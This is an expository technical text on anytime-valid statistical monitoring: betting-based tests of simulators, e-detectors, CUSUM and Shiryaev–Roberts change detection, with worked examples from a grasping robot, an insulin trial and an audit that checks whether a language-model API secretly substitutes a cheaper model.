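Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, tests the simulator itself with a *Monte Carlo e-process*, a betting test that replaces the missing probabilities with random simulations. Each step works as follows:

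1. The agent chooses an action, and the monitor records it.
2. The monitor runs the simulator M times from the current state under that action, which gives simulated outcomes y₁, …, y_M. The agent acts, which gives the real outcome x.
3. The monitor gives each of the M + 1 outcomes a positive score T. The scoring rule, which the monitor fixed before seeing x, should give high scores to outcomes that are more common in reality than in the simulator.
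4. The monitor multiplies its wealth by M + 1 times the real outcome's share of the total score:

E = (M + 1) × T(x) / (T(x) + T(y₁) + … + T(y_M)).

5. The monitor updates the scoring rule, using the real and simulated outcomes, and is ready for the next action.

Suppose the simulator predicts how long a grasp takes, and the monitor is set up to detect whether slow grasps are more common in reality. It scores any grasp longer than three seconds as 2 and any other as 1. With M = 3, the simulated grasps take 1.9, 2.2 and 2.6 seconds, and the real one takes 3.4. The real grasp has 2 of the 5 points, so the wealth is multiplied by 4 × 2/5 = 1.6. If one of the simulated grasps had been the slow one instead, the factor would have been 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

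If the simulator is right, the real grasp is another draw from the same distribution. When exactly one of the four grasps is slow, each is equally likely to be the slow one, so the real grasp is slow with probability 1/4. The expected multiplier is then 1/4 × 1.6 + 3/4 × 0.8 = 1.

The general proof uses the same symmetry. If the null hypothesis is true, then given the past and the action, the real outcome and the M simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution. They are therefore exchangeable, so their shares of the total score have the same expected value. The shares add up to 1, so each has an expected value of 1/(M + 1), and multiplying by M + 1 gives 1. The wealth is therefore a test martingale for any scoring rule, any policy and any number of simulations, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms.

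The denominator has to include the real outcome's score. In *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, Forré and Brenner (2026) explain that dividing the real outcome's score by the average of the simulated scores alone is generally not a fair bet. In the example, if a quarter of grasps are slow in both the simulator and reality, that simpler ratio has an expected value of 1.04, so the bettor would have an advantage even though the simulator is right.

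Several groups arrived at the fair version of the bet. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) develops it for general nonnegative statistics. Forré and Brenner use it mainly for independent observations, as do Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) in *SLICE*. Bortolato extends it to agents that choose actions based on earlier outcomes.

#### Learning the score

Bortolato's scores come from a *classifier*, a model that learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. It estimates how much more common each type of outcome is in reality than in simulation. At first it can't distinguish the two, so it gives every outcome the same score and the multiplier is 1. To limit losses from bad scores, Bortolato divides the initial money among 20 bettors, who stake between 5% and 100% of their wealth at each step.

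One experiment shows why the test needs the simulations even with a good classifier. The simulator produced points scattered around a curve, and the test had to detect when the real points followed a more sharply bent curve. When the simulator was right, using the classifier's estimated ratio directly as the bet caused false alarms in 10% of 400 runs. This rose to 59% with a more flexible classifier that fitted noise in the data. The Monte Carlo version had a false alarm rate of about 3% with either classifier, but the flexible one reduced its power to detect the sharper bend within 500 steps from 99% to 84%.

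### Simulating the right action from the right state

The proof requires the simulator to start from the real system's current state and to use the action the agent took. Suppose the robot now grasps only boxes, and 5% of its grasps fail, but the monitor simulates a random mix of boxes and bags, for which 10% of grasps fail. Real grasps then fail less often than simulated ones, even though the simulator has the correct failure rate for each kind of item.

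A monitor that learns this difference can increase its wealth indefinitely. With many simulations and the best scoring rule, a failure multiplies its wealth by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 and a success by 0.95/0.90 = 1.056. The expected multiplier is 1.028 and the growth rate is 0.0167 per grasp, so the monitor raises a false alarm after about 180 grasps.

In general, Bortolato shows that the expected multiplier for the best score approaches 1 + χ², where χ² is the sum over outcomes of

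(probability under the action taken − probability in the simulation)² / probability in the simulation.

For the boxes, this is 0.05²/0.10 + 0.05²/0.90 = 0.028. A score that exploits any such difference eventually causes a false alarm, which tends to come sooner the more the agent concentrates on one action.

Bortolato tested this on a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The agent chose among three arms by Thompson sampling, a method that favors arms likely to be best but still tries the others. The simulator was correct for every arm. Simulating the arm the agent had chosen gave false alarms in 2.8% of runs, while simulating arms at random gave them in every run. Forré and Brenner's score also gave a false alarm in every run when the simulated arms were random.

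When one arm was better in reality than in the simulator, the correct version detected the error after a median of 49 steps. The agent aided detection by learning to choose that arm 65% of the time, compared with 7% when the simulator was right.

#### The insulin trial

Simulating the right action is not enough if past actions still affect the system. Bortolato studied a simulated three-stage trial of five insulin-dosing strategies for type 1 diabetes, with 150 participants. After each of the first two stages, the trial could drop poorly performing strategies and reassign their participants. Because the participants who served as real patients were also simulated, Bortolato knew when the simulator being tested was right.

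The monitor raised false alarms in 2% of 100 trials when it ran the simulator from each participant's current physiological state. The rate rose to 95% when it ran the correct strategy but started each day from a resting state, because meals and insulin from the previous day still affected the real participants and some had recently changed strategy. A monitor that ignored both the history and the assigned strategy raised a false alarm in every trial.

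The version that used each participant's history also detected real errors quickly. When the participants were more resistant to insulin than the simulator assumed, the median detection delay was four participant-days. In another scenario, participants on two of the strategies ate a bedtime snack that the simulator did not model. The monitor detected this error in 99% of trials, after a median of 32 participant-days.

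In a physical system, the monitor rarely knows the exact state. A clinic would have to infer a patient's state from glucose and insulin records, and a warehouse robot has to infer the contents of a bin from camera images. Running the simulator from a single best estimate breaks the guarantee, because the simulated outcomes leave out the uncertainty about the state. The guarantee would hold if each simulation started from a state drawn at random, with the correct probabilities given the record.

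Approximate states may not cause a false alarm right away. Bortolato notes that if the resulting error is a KL divergence of δ per step, a false alarm is unlikely to come much before ln(1/α)/δ steps. For δ = 0.001 and α = 0.05, this is about 3,000 steps. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day would reach that number in three days, so even small errors can cause false alarms over a long deployment.

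### The cost of simulating and learning

The wait for a justified alarm depends on how wrong the simulator is, how many simulations the monitor runs and how well it has learned what is wrong. Each scoring rule amounts to a rival forecast r, which multiplies the simulator's probability for each outcome by its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. If q is the true distribution and p is the simulator's, the growth rate for small errors is approximately

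M/(M + 1) × [KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r)].

The expression in brackets is the growth rate of a bettor who knows the simulator's probabilities and bets on r. Having to simulate multiplies this rate by M/(M + 1), so one simulation per step keeps half of it, nine keep 90% and sixteen keep 94%. In the experiment with the curve, using one simulation instead of 64 made the median delay 1.8 times as long.

For larger errors, the factor is only approximate. Suppose the robot's simulator gives a failure rate of 0.10 and the true rate is 0.20. With the ideal score and three simulations per grasp, the growth rate falls from 0.0444 to 0.0313, which is 71% of the original rate instead of the predicted 75%. The wait rises from about 67 grasps to about 96.

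Learning what is wrong can delay detection much more than simulating does. In the experiment with the curve, the learned score detected the error after a median of 198 steps, while an ideal bettor who knew both distributions needed 35.

Bortolato shows that Bayesian updating of the score limits this loss. If the classifier uses d features of the outcomes, such as their squares, the log wealth after t steps trails that of the best fixed score in the class by at most about d ln t plus a constant. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, but guaranteeing it can make the bets too cautious. An update rule without the guarantee detected the bedtime snack after 32 participant-days instead of 51.

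#### Training the score in advance

A monitor can detect a problem sooner if its designers guess correctly what might go wrong. SLICE trains a neural network on simulations with many different parameter settings, then bets on the setting that best fits the real data so far. In the experiment with the curve, the setting was the amount of bending. SLICE had a median delay of 67 steps, compared with 58 for a score that Forré and Brenner's method fitted in advance to the correct alternative, and about 210 to 230 for scores that learned during the test.

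Scores trained in advance can also miss an error in almost every run. When the real points were spread 20% more widely instead of following a more sharply bent curve, both of these scores detected the error in only 1% of runs. Changing the bend can't reproduce the wider spread, so the best-fitting setting was the original simulator, and SLICE had no difference to bet on. The scores that learned during the test detected the error in 73% to 91% of runs.

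### An audit of a language-model API

An *API* lets customers send text to a language model over the internet and receive its replies. A provider could advertise one model and secretly use a cheaper substitute for some requests. Cortinovis and colleagues devised an audit to detect this, and Bortolato adapted it so that the auditor could choose each prompt based on earlier replies. The prompt is the action, the API is the real system, and a local copy of the advertised model is the simulator.

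The prompts asked for random output, such as a colour or a number from 1 to 100, because a substitute model would produce the possible answers at different frequencies. The advertised model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter. The substitutes were the same model stored at 4 or 3 bits per parameter, and a smaller model with about 0.5 billion parameters. All the replies came from real models, but Bortolato simulated the provider's decision to use a substitute.

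For each query, the auditor compared the API's reply with eight local replies to the same prompt. The auditor favored prompts that had earned money in earlier bets, but sent every prompt at least a tenth of the time. Comparing the API's replies with local replies to random prompts caused a false alarm in every run. When the prompts matched, false alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs. That is consistent with the 5% limit, given the number of runs.

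In the last scenario, the provider instead made the advertised model favor its common replies more strongly, raising its most common color from 23% to 44% of replies. SLICE and the score fitted in advance had both trained on replies from the 4-bit substitute.

The table gives the median number of queries before an alarm when prompts are chosen adaptively. The substitute answered 30% of queries in the first three results columns, and the altered model answered every query in the last. For each cell with a number, at least 96% of runs raised an alarm within 400 queries.

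| Score | 4-bit substitute | 3-bit substitute | Smaller model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLICE | 72 | 109 | 95 | Never |
| Forré and Brenner, fitted in advance | 41 | 50 | 48 | Never |
| Forré and Brenner, learned during the audit | 177 | 131 | 94 | 78 |
| Bortolato, learned during the audit | 218 | 162 | 109 | 78 |
| Average wealth of the second and fourth scores | 50 | 66 | 56 | 95 |

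Although both pretrained scores were trained on a different substitute, they also detected the 3-bit version and the smaller model, usually faster than the scores that learned during the audit. They failed on the altered model because its replies were closer to the advertised model's than to the expected substitute's. Bets on the expected substitute therefore lost money, and SLICE stopped betting after estimating that the substitute answered no queries.

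Averaging the wealth of a pretrained score and a learned one worked well in every scenario. It was within 16 queries of the faster of the two when the provider used a substitute, and it still detected the altered model. The average is therefore a better choice than a pretrained score alone for an auditor who doesn't know what a provider might do.

Choosing prompts adaptively also reduced the number of queries needed for every score that could detect the change. The largest reduction was 61%, from 59 queries to 23, for the score fitted in advance when the smaller model answered half of the colour and number queries. The auditor learned to ask more often for colours, on which the models differed most.

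### Actions the agent never takes

The null hypothesis covers only the actions that the agent takes. If the robot always picks boxes, its simulator's errors about bags can never justify an alarm, however large they are. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that the simulator is *interventionally correct*, a term that Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) reserve in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* for simulators that give the right distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of actions.

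The gap matters for planning because an agent uses its world model to compare actions before choosing one. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that bags are hard to grasp, the robot may avoid them and never collect the evidence needed to correct the model. In *Twin*, 92.9% of the actions the agent chose followed a route it had already tried in its simulator, so its log consists mostly of actions selected using its model.

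Rarely chosen actions also take longer to test. Suppose the simulator is right about boxes, but the true failure rate for bags is 30% instead of 15%. An ideal bettor needs about 42 bag grasps to reach a wealth of 20. If bags make up 10% of the grasps, this takes about 420 grasps in total, and if they make up 1%, about 4,200. In the insulin trial, bedtime snacks affected two strategies. Separate monitors for each strategy identified one of these in 99% of trials, but the other in only 64%. The trial usually dropped the second one after about ten participant-days.

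If the actions are safe enough, engineers can make the agent try each one occasionally, as the API auditor did with prompts. Old logs from human operators may cover more actions, but they can be misleading if the operators used information they didn't record. For example, an operator may let the robot grasp only undamaged bags without recording which bags are damaged. The logged failure rate could then be 10%, and a monitor could raise a false alarm even though the simulator correctly predicts that 15% of grasps would fail across all bags.

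Cornish and colleagues show that records of this kind cannot prove a simulator interventionally correct without strong assumptions, such as that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Their test can still show that a simulator is wrong without those assumptions. It calculates the range of average outcomes that the records allow for a given sequence of actions, and rejects the simulator if its predictions fall outside that range.

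## CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

A test martingale that starts at deployment is slow to detect a late change, because the bettor loses money for as long as the model is right. In the robot example, a bet on a failure rate of 0.20 loses 0.0367 of log wealth per grasp on average while the true rate is 0.10. After 1,000 such grasps, the log wealth is about −37 and the wealth itself is about 10⁻¹⁶. If the packaging changes then, the log wealth has to climb back to 0 and on to 3.0, the logarithm of 20. At 0.0444 per grasp, this takes

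(36.7 + 3.0) / 0.0444 ≈ 894 grasps,

compared with 67 if the rate had been 0.20 from the start. The delay keeps growing with the age of the deployment. At 1,000 grasps a day, a change after a year of good service would take about ten months to detect.

A bettor that estimates the failure rate from the record loses much less while the model is right, because its bets shrink as its estimate approaches 0.10. But when the rate changes, the old grasps dominate the estimate, so the bettor is slow to detect the change. By a rough calculation, it needs about 440 grasps to detect a change that occurs after 1,000 grasps, and about 8,000 to detect one that occurs after a year.

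### Restarting the bets

A bettor who knew when the packaging would change could wait until then to start betting with a fresh unit of money. CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure approximate this strategy without needing the time of the change. Let Lₙ be the multiplier for grasp n, which is 2 after a failure and 8/9 after a success.

CUSUM, which Page introduced for factory inspection, tops the bettor's wealth up to 1 before any grasp at which it has fallen below 1:

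Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), with M₀ = 0.

On a logarithmic scale, this is a running total that rises by 0.69 after each failure and falls by 0.12 after each success. If the total is negative, it resets to zero before the next grasp.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, gives the bettor a new unit before every grasp, whether or not the bettor needs it:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

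The next table applies both rules to the ten grasps from the earlier example.

| Grasp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Single martingale | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| CUSUM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.97 |
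| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.89 | 1.68 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.91 | 6.14 | 6.35 | 14.70 | 13.96 | 13.29 |

At grasp 2, CUSUM raises 0.89 to 1 and multiplies by 8/9, which gives 0.89 again. At grasp 3, it raises 0.89 to 1 again, and the failure doubles this to 2. Shiryaev–Roberts instead adds 1 to 0.89 at grasp 2 and multiplies by 8/9 to get 1.68. At grasp 3, it adds 1 to 1.68, and the failure doubles the sum to 5.36.

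Suppose a new bettor starts with 1 unit before each grasp and bets on a failure rate of 0.20 from then on. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total wealth of all these bettors, and CUSUM is the wealth of the richest one. After ten grasps, the richest is the bettor who started at grasp 3 and has seen two failures and six successes, for a wealth of 2² × (8/9)⁶ = 1.97.

If the packaging changes after grasp 1,000, one of the bettors starts at grasp 1,001 with no earlier losses. Both statistics are at least as large as that bettor's wealth, so a long period of accurate predictions before the change no longer slows detection.

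Shiryaev–Roberts gives the bettor a new unit at every grasp, which weakens the limit on false alarms because Ville's inequality applies only to a bettor who starts with 1 unit and never receives more. A threshold of 20 is therefore far too low. On average, the robot's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic would pass it within 42 grasps even if the model were right.

### The e-detector and its average run length

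Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, identify the property that replaces Ville's inequality. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative process M that starts at 0 and satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. In betting terms, the bettor receives one unit per observation and, if the null hypothesis is true, cannot expect to have more money at the end than the total received.

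Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at the first time N when M reaches a threshold A. The average run length is then at least A. If E[N] is infinite, this is obvious. Otherwise the alarm is certain to come eventually, and M is at least A when it does, so

A ≤ E[M at time N] ≤ E[N].

A threshold of 1,000 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 grasps before the first false alarm.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector because its expected value when the monitor stops is at most E[τ]. Whether the monitor is still running at grasp j depends only on the first j − 1 grasps. If it is, the bettor who starts at grasp j begins with 1 unit and makes only fair bets, so that bettor's expected wealth when the monitor stops is at most 1. The expected total over all bettors is therefore at most the sum over j of P(τ ≥ j), which equals E[τ]. CUSUM is an e-detector too, because the richest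 bettor's wealth cannot exceed the total.

The proof needs only an e-process that can start at any time. It does not require independent observations, a known distribution before the change or even a single null distribution. Engineers can therefore restart most of the earlier tests in the same way, including the test that an expected loss stays below a limit. The one-line updates work when all the bettors use the same multiplier at each step. For more general e-processes, the monitor may have to keep a separate game for every start time, so each update takes longer as the record grows.

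An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. If the engineers do not know how high the failure rate might rise, they can run Shiryaev–Roberts with bets on 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 and raise an alarm when the average of the three statistics reaches the threshold. Shin and colleagues warn that the largest of the three is not necessarily an e-detector.

One example applies the method to the scoring record of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The null hypothesis was that the team's expected margin was −1 point or worse, and the monitor was set up to detect an improvement to above +1. The only assumption was that no margin would exceed 80 points. The threshold was set so that a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average, which is more than ten seasons. The monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star LeBron James had returned to the team. Setting the threshold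 did not require modeling the scores or simulating games.

#### Setting a lower threshold for CUSUM

A CUSUM threshold of A often gives an average run length far above A, because CUSUM uses only the richest bettor's wealth. If the robot's grasps fail independently at a rate of exactly 0.10, a standard approximation puts CUSUM's average run length at about 37,000 grasps for a threshold of 1,000. A threshold of about 30 would be enough for an average run length of 1,000. For Shiryaev–Roberts, a threshold of 1,000 gives an average run length of about 1,300, so there is much less to gain from lowering the threshold.

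*Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) suggests finding a CUSUM threshold by simulation, which requires a good model of the data before the change. If the null hypothesis is only that the failure rate never exceeds 0.10, the rate may vary in ways that nobody can simulate. In that case, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold A, because it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM with the same threshold and has the same guarantee.

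### Two limits on false alarms

A test martingale has a *lifetime limit*: the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most α. An e-detector has a run-length guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur. The difference matters for a robot that may work for years. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) points out that the chance that CUSUM with a fixed threshold has raised a false alarm approaches 1 as monitoring continues.

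Engineers can tolerate occasional false alarms if each one requires only, say, a ten-minute inspection, after which the monitor restarts from zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, interprets the reciprocal of the average run length as the false alarm rate under this routine. For Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold A, *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports that false alarms occur on at most 1/A of observations in the long run. *Testing randomness* (2019) derives the corresponding result for CUSUM by using the fact that Shiryaev–Roberts raises alarms more often.

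At 1,000 grasps a day, a run length of 1,000 allows about one false alarm a day. If the engineers want at most one a year, they need a threshold of 365,000. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 365,000 lengthens the first-order delay from 156 grasps to 288.

#### What an average can hide

Average run length alone is a poor guide to when false alarms occur. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a monitor that flips a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at observation 1 or observation 7. Its average run length is 4, yet half of its false alarms come at the first observation. A designer could make the average run length as large as desired by delaying the later alarm, and the chance of an immediate false alarm would still be 50%.

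E-detectors rule this out. With threshold A, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/A. The proof is similar to the one for the run length, with M evaluated at the alarm or at time t, whichever comes first. The expected value of M at that point is at most t, and it is at least A times the probability of an alarm by time t. With a threshold of 365,000, the chance of a false alarm on the robot's first day is at most about 0.27%.

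The number of observations may also depend on the data. If the engineers retire the robot early after a run of bad luck, the chance of a false alarm before retirement is at most 1/A times the expected number of grasps. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this bound for every such stopping time is equivalent to putting a threshold on some e-detector. The same approach works when time is counted in inspections, which suits a monitor that learns the outcomes of only some actions.

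The stronger guarantee is a drawback for engineers who mainly fear faults at startup. Ramdas considers normally distributed observations with variance 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 1 at the change. One monitor raises an alarm if the first observation exceeds 1.28, which has a 10% chance when nothing is wrong, or if a later one exceeds 2.36. Its average run length is exactly 100. If the mean is 1 from the start, the monitor detects this at the first observation with probability 39%. No e-detector with a threshold of 100 can detect it that early with probability above 9.2%, because its false-alarm probability at the first observation is at most 1%. For changes that occur later, the monitor takes 11.5 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 10.8 for one that uses a constant cut-off.

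#### Why a lifetime limit slows detection with age

A monitor can restart its bets and still keep a lifetime limit on false alarms if it divides one unit of money among all possible start times. The bettor who starts at grasp τ receives a share w(τ), and the shares add up to 1. The total wealth, including money not yet bet, is then a test martingale, so if the monitor raises an alarm when this wealth reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.

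But the later bettors must receive very little, because infinitely many shares have to fit into one unit. A bettor with a share of w(τ) has to multiply it by 1/(α × w(τ)) to trigger the alarm alone. The first-order delay is therefore

[ln(1/α) + ln(1/w(τ))] / growth rate.

With shares of 1/(τ(τ+1)), the second term is about 2 ln τ, so every tenfold increase in the robot's age adds about 104 grasps to the delay. This growth is much slower than the single martingale's, whose delay grows in proportion to age.

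Huang and Veeravalli obtain a similar result by letting the CUSUM threshold rise over time. One version of their rule sets the threshold at grasp n to 1.645n²/α, where 1.645 is the sum of 1/n² over all n. With α = 0.05 and a change after 1,000 grasps, the robot's first-order delay is about 405 grasps. They also prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable for a monitor that must limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period and detect changes reliably throughout it.

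### Comparing the delays

The table gives first-order delays for the robot when the failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The mixture uses the shares 1/(τ(τ+1)), and every method uses bets designed for a failure rate of 0.20.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Change after 1,000 grasps | Change after 1,000,000 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single martingale, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance ever | 894 | About 826,000 |
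| Mixture over start times, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance ever | 379 | 690 |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | At least 1,000 grasps on average before a false alarm | 156 | 156 |

Each figure is approximate. It is the log wealth the bettor still has to gain, divided by the growth rate, and it ignores random variation and overshoot. For the mixture, it also ignores bettors who started shortly before or after the change, whose money makes the alarm come sooner. CUSUM's alarm usually comes a little sooner too, because its statistic may already be above 1 when the change happens.

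CUSUM's shorter delay also partly reflects its weaker guarantee. For a fairer comparison, suppose the robot will make a million grasps in its lifetime. Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 20 million has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in that time, by the bound t/A. Its first-order delay is 379 grasps whenever the change comes. The mixture has the same delay for a change after 1,000 grasps, a shorter delay for earlier changes and a longer one for later changes. An e-detector with a high threshold is therefore a good alternative to the mixture if the engineers know roughly how many grasps the robot will make, but only the mixture keeps its 5% limit indefinitely.

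### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor uses a mixture over start times to detect changes in a model's calibration. It calculates a conformal p-value for each new PIT value, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins, and counts how many earlier p-values fell into each. The multiplier eₜ is the number of bins times the share of earlier counts in the bin where the new p-value falls. This is a bet that new p-values will fall where earlier ones clustered. Each bin starts with a count of 1, so eₜ is never zero.

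The shares are wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the update takes one line:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, except that it adds a shrinking amount at each step instead of 1. With the robot's simpler multipliers, the first three grasps in the example would give 8/9 × 0.50 = 0.44, then 8/9 × (0.44 + 0.17) = 0.54, then 2 × (0.54 + 0.08) = 1.25.

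After t observations, 1/(t+1) of the original unit is still unallocated. Adding this remainder to Mₜ gives a test martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that Mₜ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

#### The FriedmanDrift experiment

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic data stream for regression. Farran trained a neural network on 10,000 examples to forecast a normal distribution for each outcome, then ran it on 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after. PITMonitor used 100 bins and a false-alarm limit of 5%.

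There were three kinds of drift: an abrupt change that affected all inputs, a gradual one that took 500 observations, and a local one that spread to more of the input space in abrupt steps. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector.

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm before the drift | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Drift detected | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Mean delay, abrupt drift | 77 | 27 |
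| Mean delay, gradual drift | 189 | 27 |
| Mean delay, spreading local drift | 1,919 | 115 |

The detection rates were the same for all three kinds of drift. Every detector's false alarms and detections add up to 100%, so each detected the drift in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. But PITMonitor was very slow when the drift was local. The early stages of local drift barely changed the distribution of PIT values, and the evidence built up only as the drift spread.

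ADWIN did better on every measure in this experiment. The reason to prefer PITMonitor is its lifetime limit on false alarms, because ADWIN's false-alarm rate of 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 observations and could rise on a longer stream. Some other detectors did far worse, including Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, which raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams. Farran ran all the rival detectors with a software library's default settings, so this result reflects a badly chosen threshold more than a flaw in the method.

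PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened. After an alarm, it picks the starting point after which the p-values give the strongest evidence against uniformity. The average error was 1.2 observations for abrupt drift and 6.8 for gradual drift. For local drift it was 1,839, because the estimate usually fell in a late, strong stage of the drift instead of at its beginning.

#### The fading signal

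As in other conformal tests, values from after the change soon enter PITMonitor's record, so the evidence per observation shrinks. Suppose the robot's failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after 1,000 grasps. At first, 10% of the grasps in the record are failures, and the best bet against the record grows by 0.044 per grasp. After 500 grasps at the new rate, the record contains 13% failures and the growth rate falls to 0.017. After 1,000, it is 0.009. If the monitor has not raised an alarm by then, it may never raise one.

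The total evidence available after a change is therefore limited, and it is smaller when the change comes early. For the robot, the total is about 0.0367 per grasp made before the change, or 3.7 if the change comes after 100 grasps. With PITMonitor's shares, a bettor who starts at grasp 101 needs a log wealth gain of about 12 to trigger the alarm alone. By this estimate, the monitor can be expected to detect the change only if it comes after about 400 sound grasps.

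After a long stable period, the bins hold so many old counts that the bets adapt slowly to a change, and the new bettors' shares are tiny. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting them periodically. In the experiment, the drift always began after 2,500 observations, so the results don't show how much performance worsens after a much longer stable period.

### When nobody knows the rate before the change

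The robot's CUSUM tests against a failure rate of 0.10, so its guarantee depends on engineers knowing the normal failure rate. In a new warehouse, they may know only that the rate should stay constant. They want an alarm if it rises or falls, whatever its starting value.

Earlier e-detectors generally require engineers to divide the possible distributions in advance into those that are normal and those that count as a change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method runs a separate Shiryaev–Roberts statistic against each candidate constant rate and reports the smallest. If the rate has stayed constant, one candidate is correct, and the statistic for that candidate is an e-detector. The reported value never exceeds that statistic, so the run-length guarantee holds.

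An alarm therefore means that the data have ruled out every constant rate. Suppose the rate was 0.10 for a long time and is now 0.20. The recent grasps are evidence against a constant rate of 0.10, and the older ones are evidence against 0.20. Rates in between are harder to exclude because each is only moderately far from the true rate in both periods.

To get a lifetime limit instead, Saha and Ramdas give the later start times smaller shares, as PITMonitor does. Their shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to

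1 / (τ × (1 + ln τ)²).

The extra log wealth that a late bettor needs then grows roughly as ln τ instead of 2 ln τ. These shares would also work in a monitor that knows the original rate. For the robot's mixture, they would cut the first-order delay from 379 to about 328 grasps if the change comes after 1,000 grasps, and from 690 to about 512 if it comes after a million.

In a simulation with normally distributed observations, the mean shifted after 500 observations and the threshold was 1,000. The new method detected the shift sooner than an older method based on repeated confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid under continuous monitoring. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations with the new method and 28.5 with the older one. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delays were 5.2 and 6.3. For a monitor that knows the means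 before and after the shift, the first-order formula gives delays of 13.8 observations for the smaller shift and 3.5 for the larger.

Not knowing the original rate can add much more delay when outcomes are binary. In another experiment, the success rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after about 3,500 observations, and the threshold was 100,000. The first-order formula gives a delay of 132 observations, but the median was 314. Saha and Ramdas used a simplified statistic with only two start times, so the full method might do somewhat better. They attribute the gap partly to the limited number of observations before the change and partly to the need to learn the rates.

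The method often misses very early changes, for the same reason as PITMonitor. If the packaging changes after ten grasps, the record looks almost the same as if the rate had been 0.20 all along, which the null hypothesis allows. A monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms must never raise an alarm in at least 95% of runs with a constant rate of 0.20, so it will often miss this change too. Since some changes are never detected, the average delay is infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead prove that the delay is short with high probability when the change comes late enough.

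The method also takes more computation than CUSUM's one-line update. The exact versions keep a game for every start time and search for the candidate with the smallest total, so each new observation takes more work as the record grows. In return, the method can detect more than changes in an average. Saha and Ramdas also give a version for two-state Markov chains, which could detect that the robot's failures have started to cluster even if the overall failure rate stays at 10%.

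## How much harm precedes detection

CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 takes about 156 grasps to detect a rise in the robot's failure rate from 0.10 to 0.20. During those grasps, the robot drops about 16 more items than its model predicted. A better monitor could reduce these extra drops but not eliminate them, because there is a proven limit on how quickly any monitor can react at a given rate of false alarms.

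### The limit on speed

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how fast a monitor can react to a change. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of this early work grew out of collaborations with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. Lorden judged a monitor by its worst case, the expected delay when the change comes at the least favorable time and after the least favorable observations. If the average run length is at least A, this delay is at least about

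ln A / KL(q‖p),

where p is the distribution before the change and q the distribution after it. CUSUM approaches this limit as A grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, went further and proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. The proof covers independent observations and requires both distributions to be known, as Moustakides later noted in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*.

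The expression is the waiting-time formula for a bettor, with A in place of 1/α. A rough argument shows why no other method can do much better. After 100 grasps at a failure rate of 0.20, a typical record is about 85 times as probable at that rate as at 0.10. A monitor that usually catches the change within 100 grasps must respond to most such records. But a sound robot also produces them by chance, in roughly one of every 85 batches of 100 grasps, and the monitor raises a false alarm. To react sooner, it would have to respond to weaker evidence, which occurs by chance more often.

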